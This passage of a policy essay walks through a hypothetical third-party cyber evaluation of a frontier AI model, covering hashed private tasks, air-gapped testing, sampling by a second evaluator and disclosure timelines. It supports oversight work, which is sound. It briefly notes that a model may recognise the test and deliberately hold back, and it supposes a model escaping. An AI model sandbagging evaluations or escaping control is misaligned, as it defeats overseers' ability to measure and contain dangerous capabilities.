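The evaluator needs much more detail than the public does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that does not answer a dangerous question. An evaluator who can read the company's hidden instructions to the model can tell whether it lacked the knowledge or was following an instruction to refuse. If these details leaked, attackers could use them too.

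### A cyber evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three months and claims that the model cannot reliably break into a well-defended business network without human help. An evaluator tests this claim with 200 private tasks, each set in a copy of such a network. The numbers in this example are invented, but nearly every step has a precedent.

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a threshold, as financial auditors do before they look at the books. Here the claim fails if the model breaks into more than 20 of the 200 networks, and the company promises to delay the release if that happens. A company could ask for a threshold it is sure to meet, so officials who know what attackers can already do should approve it.

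2. The evaluator publishes a hash of each task and its scoring rules, and the company publishes a hash of the model. Operators of some nuclear fuel factories similarly commit themselves to their production data before they learn what inspectors will check. The evaluator adds a long random string to each task before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a task, hash the guess and see whether it matched. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which tested AI agents on nonpublic tasks, published a list of hashes with anonymised results, so readers can recalculate its tables. Hashes would reveal a later change to the tasks, but not whether the tasks were hard or whether the company had already trained the model on them.

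3. The evaluator runs the test at the company, using a version of the model that does not refuse. The weights stay on the company's machines. As under managed access in nuclear inspections, the company may hide its training methods but must show the full record of every attempt. The test computers have no physical connection to the internet, so a wrong setting cannot let the model reach real systems. The model may still recognise the test and hold back, and no older regime offers a reliable remedy for that.

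4. The evaluator submits all 200 results. Only then does a second evaluator, chosen and paid by a public fund, pick 40 tasks at random and check the records. This combines the PCAOB's inspections with the Gujarat experiment. If the first evaluator had misreported 20 results, the sample would miss them all about 1% of the time. If it had misreported only two, the sample would miss both about 64% of the time, so the second evaluator should check every task when the score is close to the threshold. It can also run some tasks again, but a different result would not prove a mistake. A model that succeeds at a task half the time will give a different result in half of the reruns.

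Suppose the model breaks into 46 networks, or 23%. With 200 tasks, chance would rarely move the score by more than about six percentage points, so the model is clearly over the 10% threshold. It has also found two unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Four groups now learn different things:

| Who | What they learn | What stays private from them | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The claim, the threshold and the verdict; who tested the model and who paid; whether the second evaluator agreed; what kinds of detail are missing | Tasks, attack methods and scores for each type of target | The IAEA's Safeguards Statement |
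| Customers and defenders | Which systems are most at risk and how to protect them; for each software maker, full details of its own weakness | Weaknesses in other makers' software | NASA's alerts about urgent hazards |
| Both evaluators | Tasks, full test records and use of the model without refusals | Weights and training methods | Nuclear inspectors |
| Government | The verdict and detailed scores at once; test records on request | Weights and unrelated trade secrets | Bank examiners |

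The evaluator tells the software makers and the government about the weaknesses on the same day, so officials have no chance to ask for one to stay unfixed. Other defenders get a few weeks' warning before the public verdict, but a warning to thousands of organisations will probably leak, so the first warning should go only to those that run critical services.

The public verdict appears on the day of release or 60 days after the test, whichever comes first, so the company can't bury a bad result by cancelling the release. Accident investigators similarly publish a preliminary report within 30 days. If attackers start using the same methods earlier, the evaluator publishes at once, since by then secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. If the model escapes or someone steals the weights, the company tells the government within 24 hours. A state could add this requirement to its incident-reporting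 rules. Illinois has now adopted such rules too, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. When the evaluator retires a task, it publishes the task and its random string so that anyone can check them against the original hash and judge how hard the task was.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software weaknesses its models find, which contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the software when an agreed period of secrecy ends. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 weaknesses reported to them, or about 12%.

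A strict deadline would therefore expose many weaknesses that attackers could still use, but waiting for every fix might keep some of them secret for years. In the example, the evaluator could name the software at the deadline and explain how to reduce the risk, but withhold the details of the attack until a fix exists. Skilled attackers might still work out the attack from the software's name.

The company may also retrain the model after the test. The hash would then no longer match, and the verdict would not apply to the new version. A retest with 50 fresh tasks might take a few days, which is reasonable for a major update, but a company that changes its model every week would quickly use up the evaluator's supply of tasks. For small changes, the evaluator would probably have to accept the company's word that the model had not become better at hacking.
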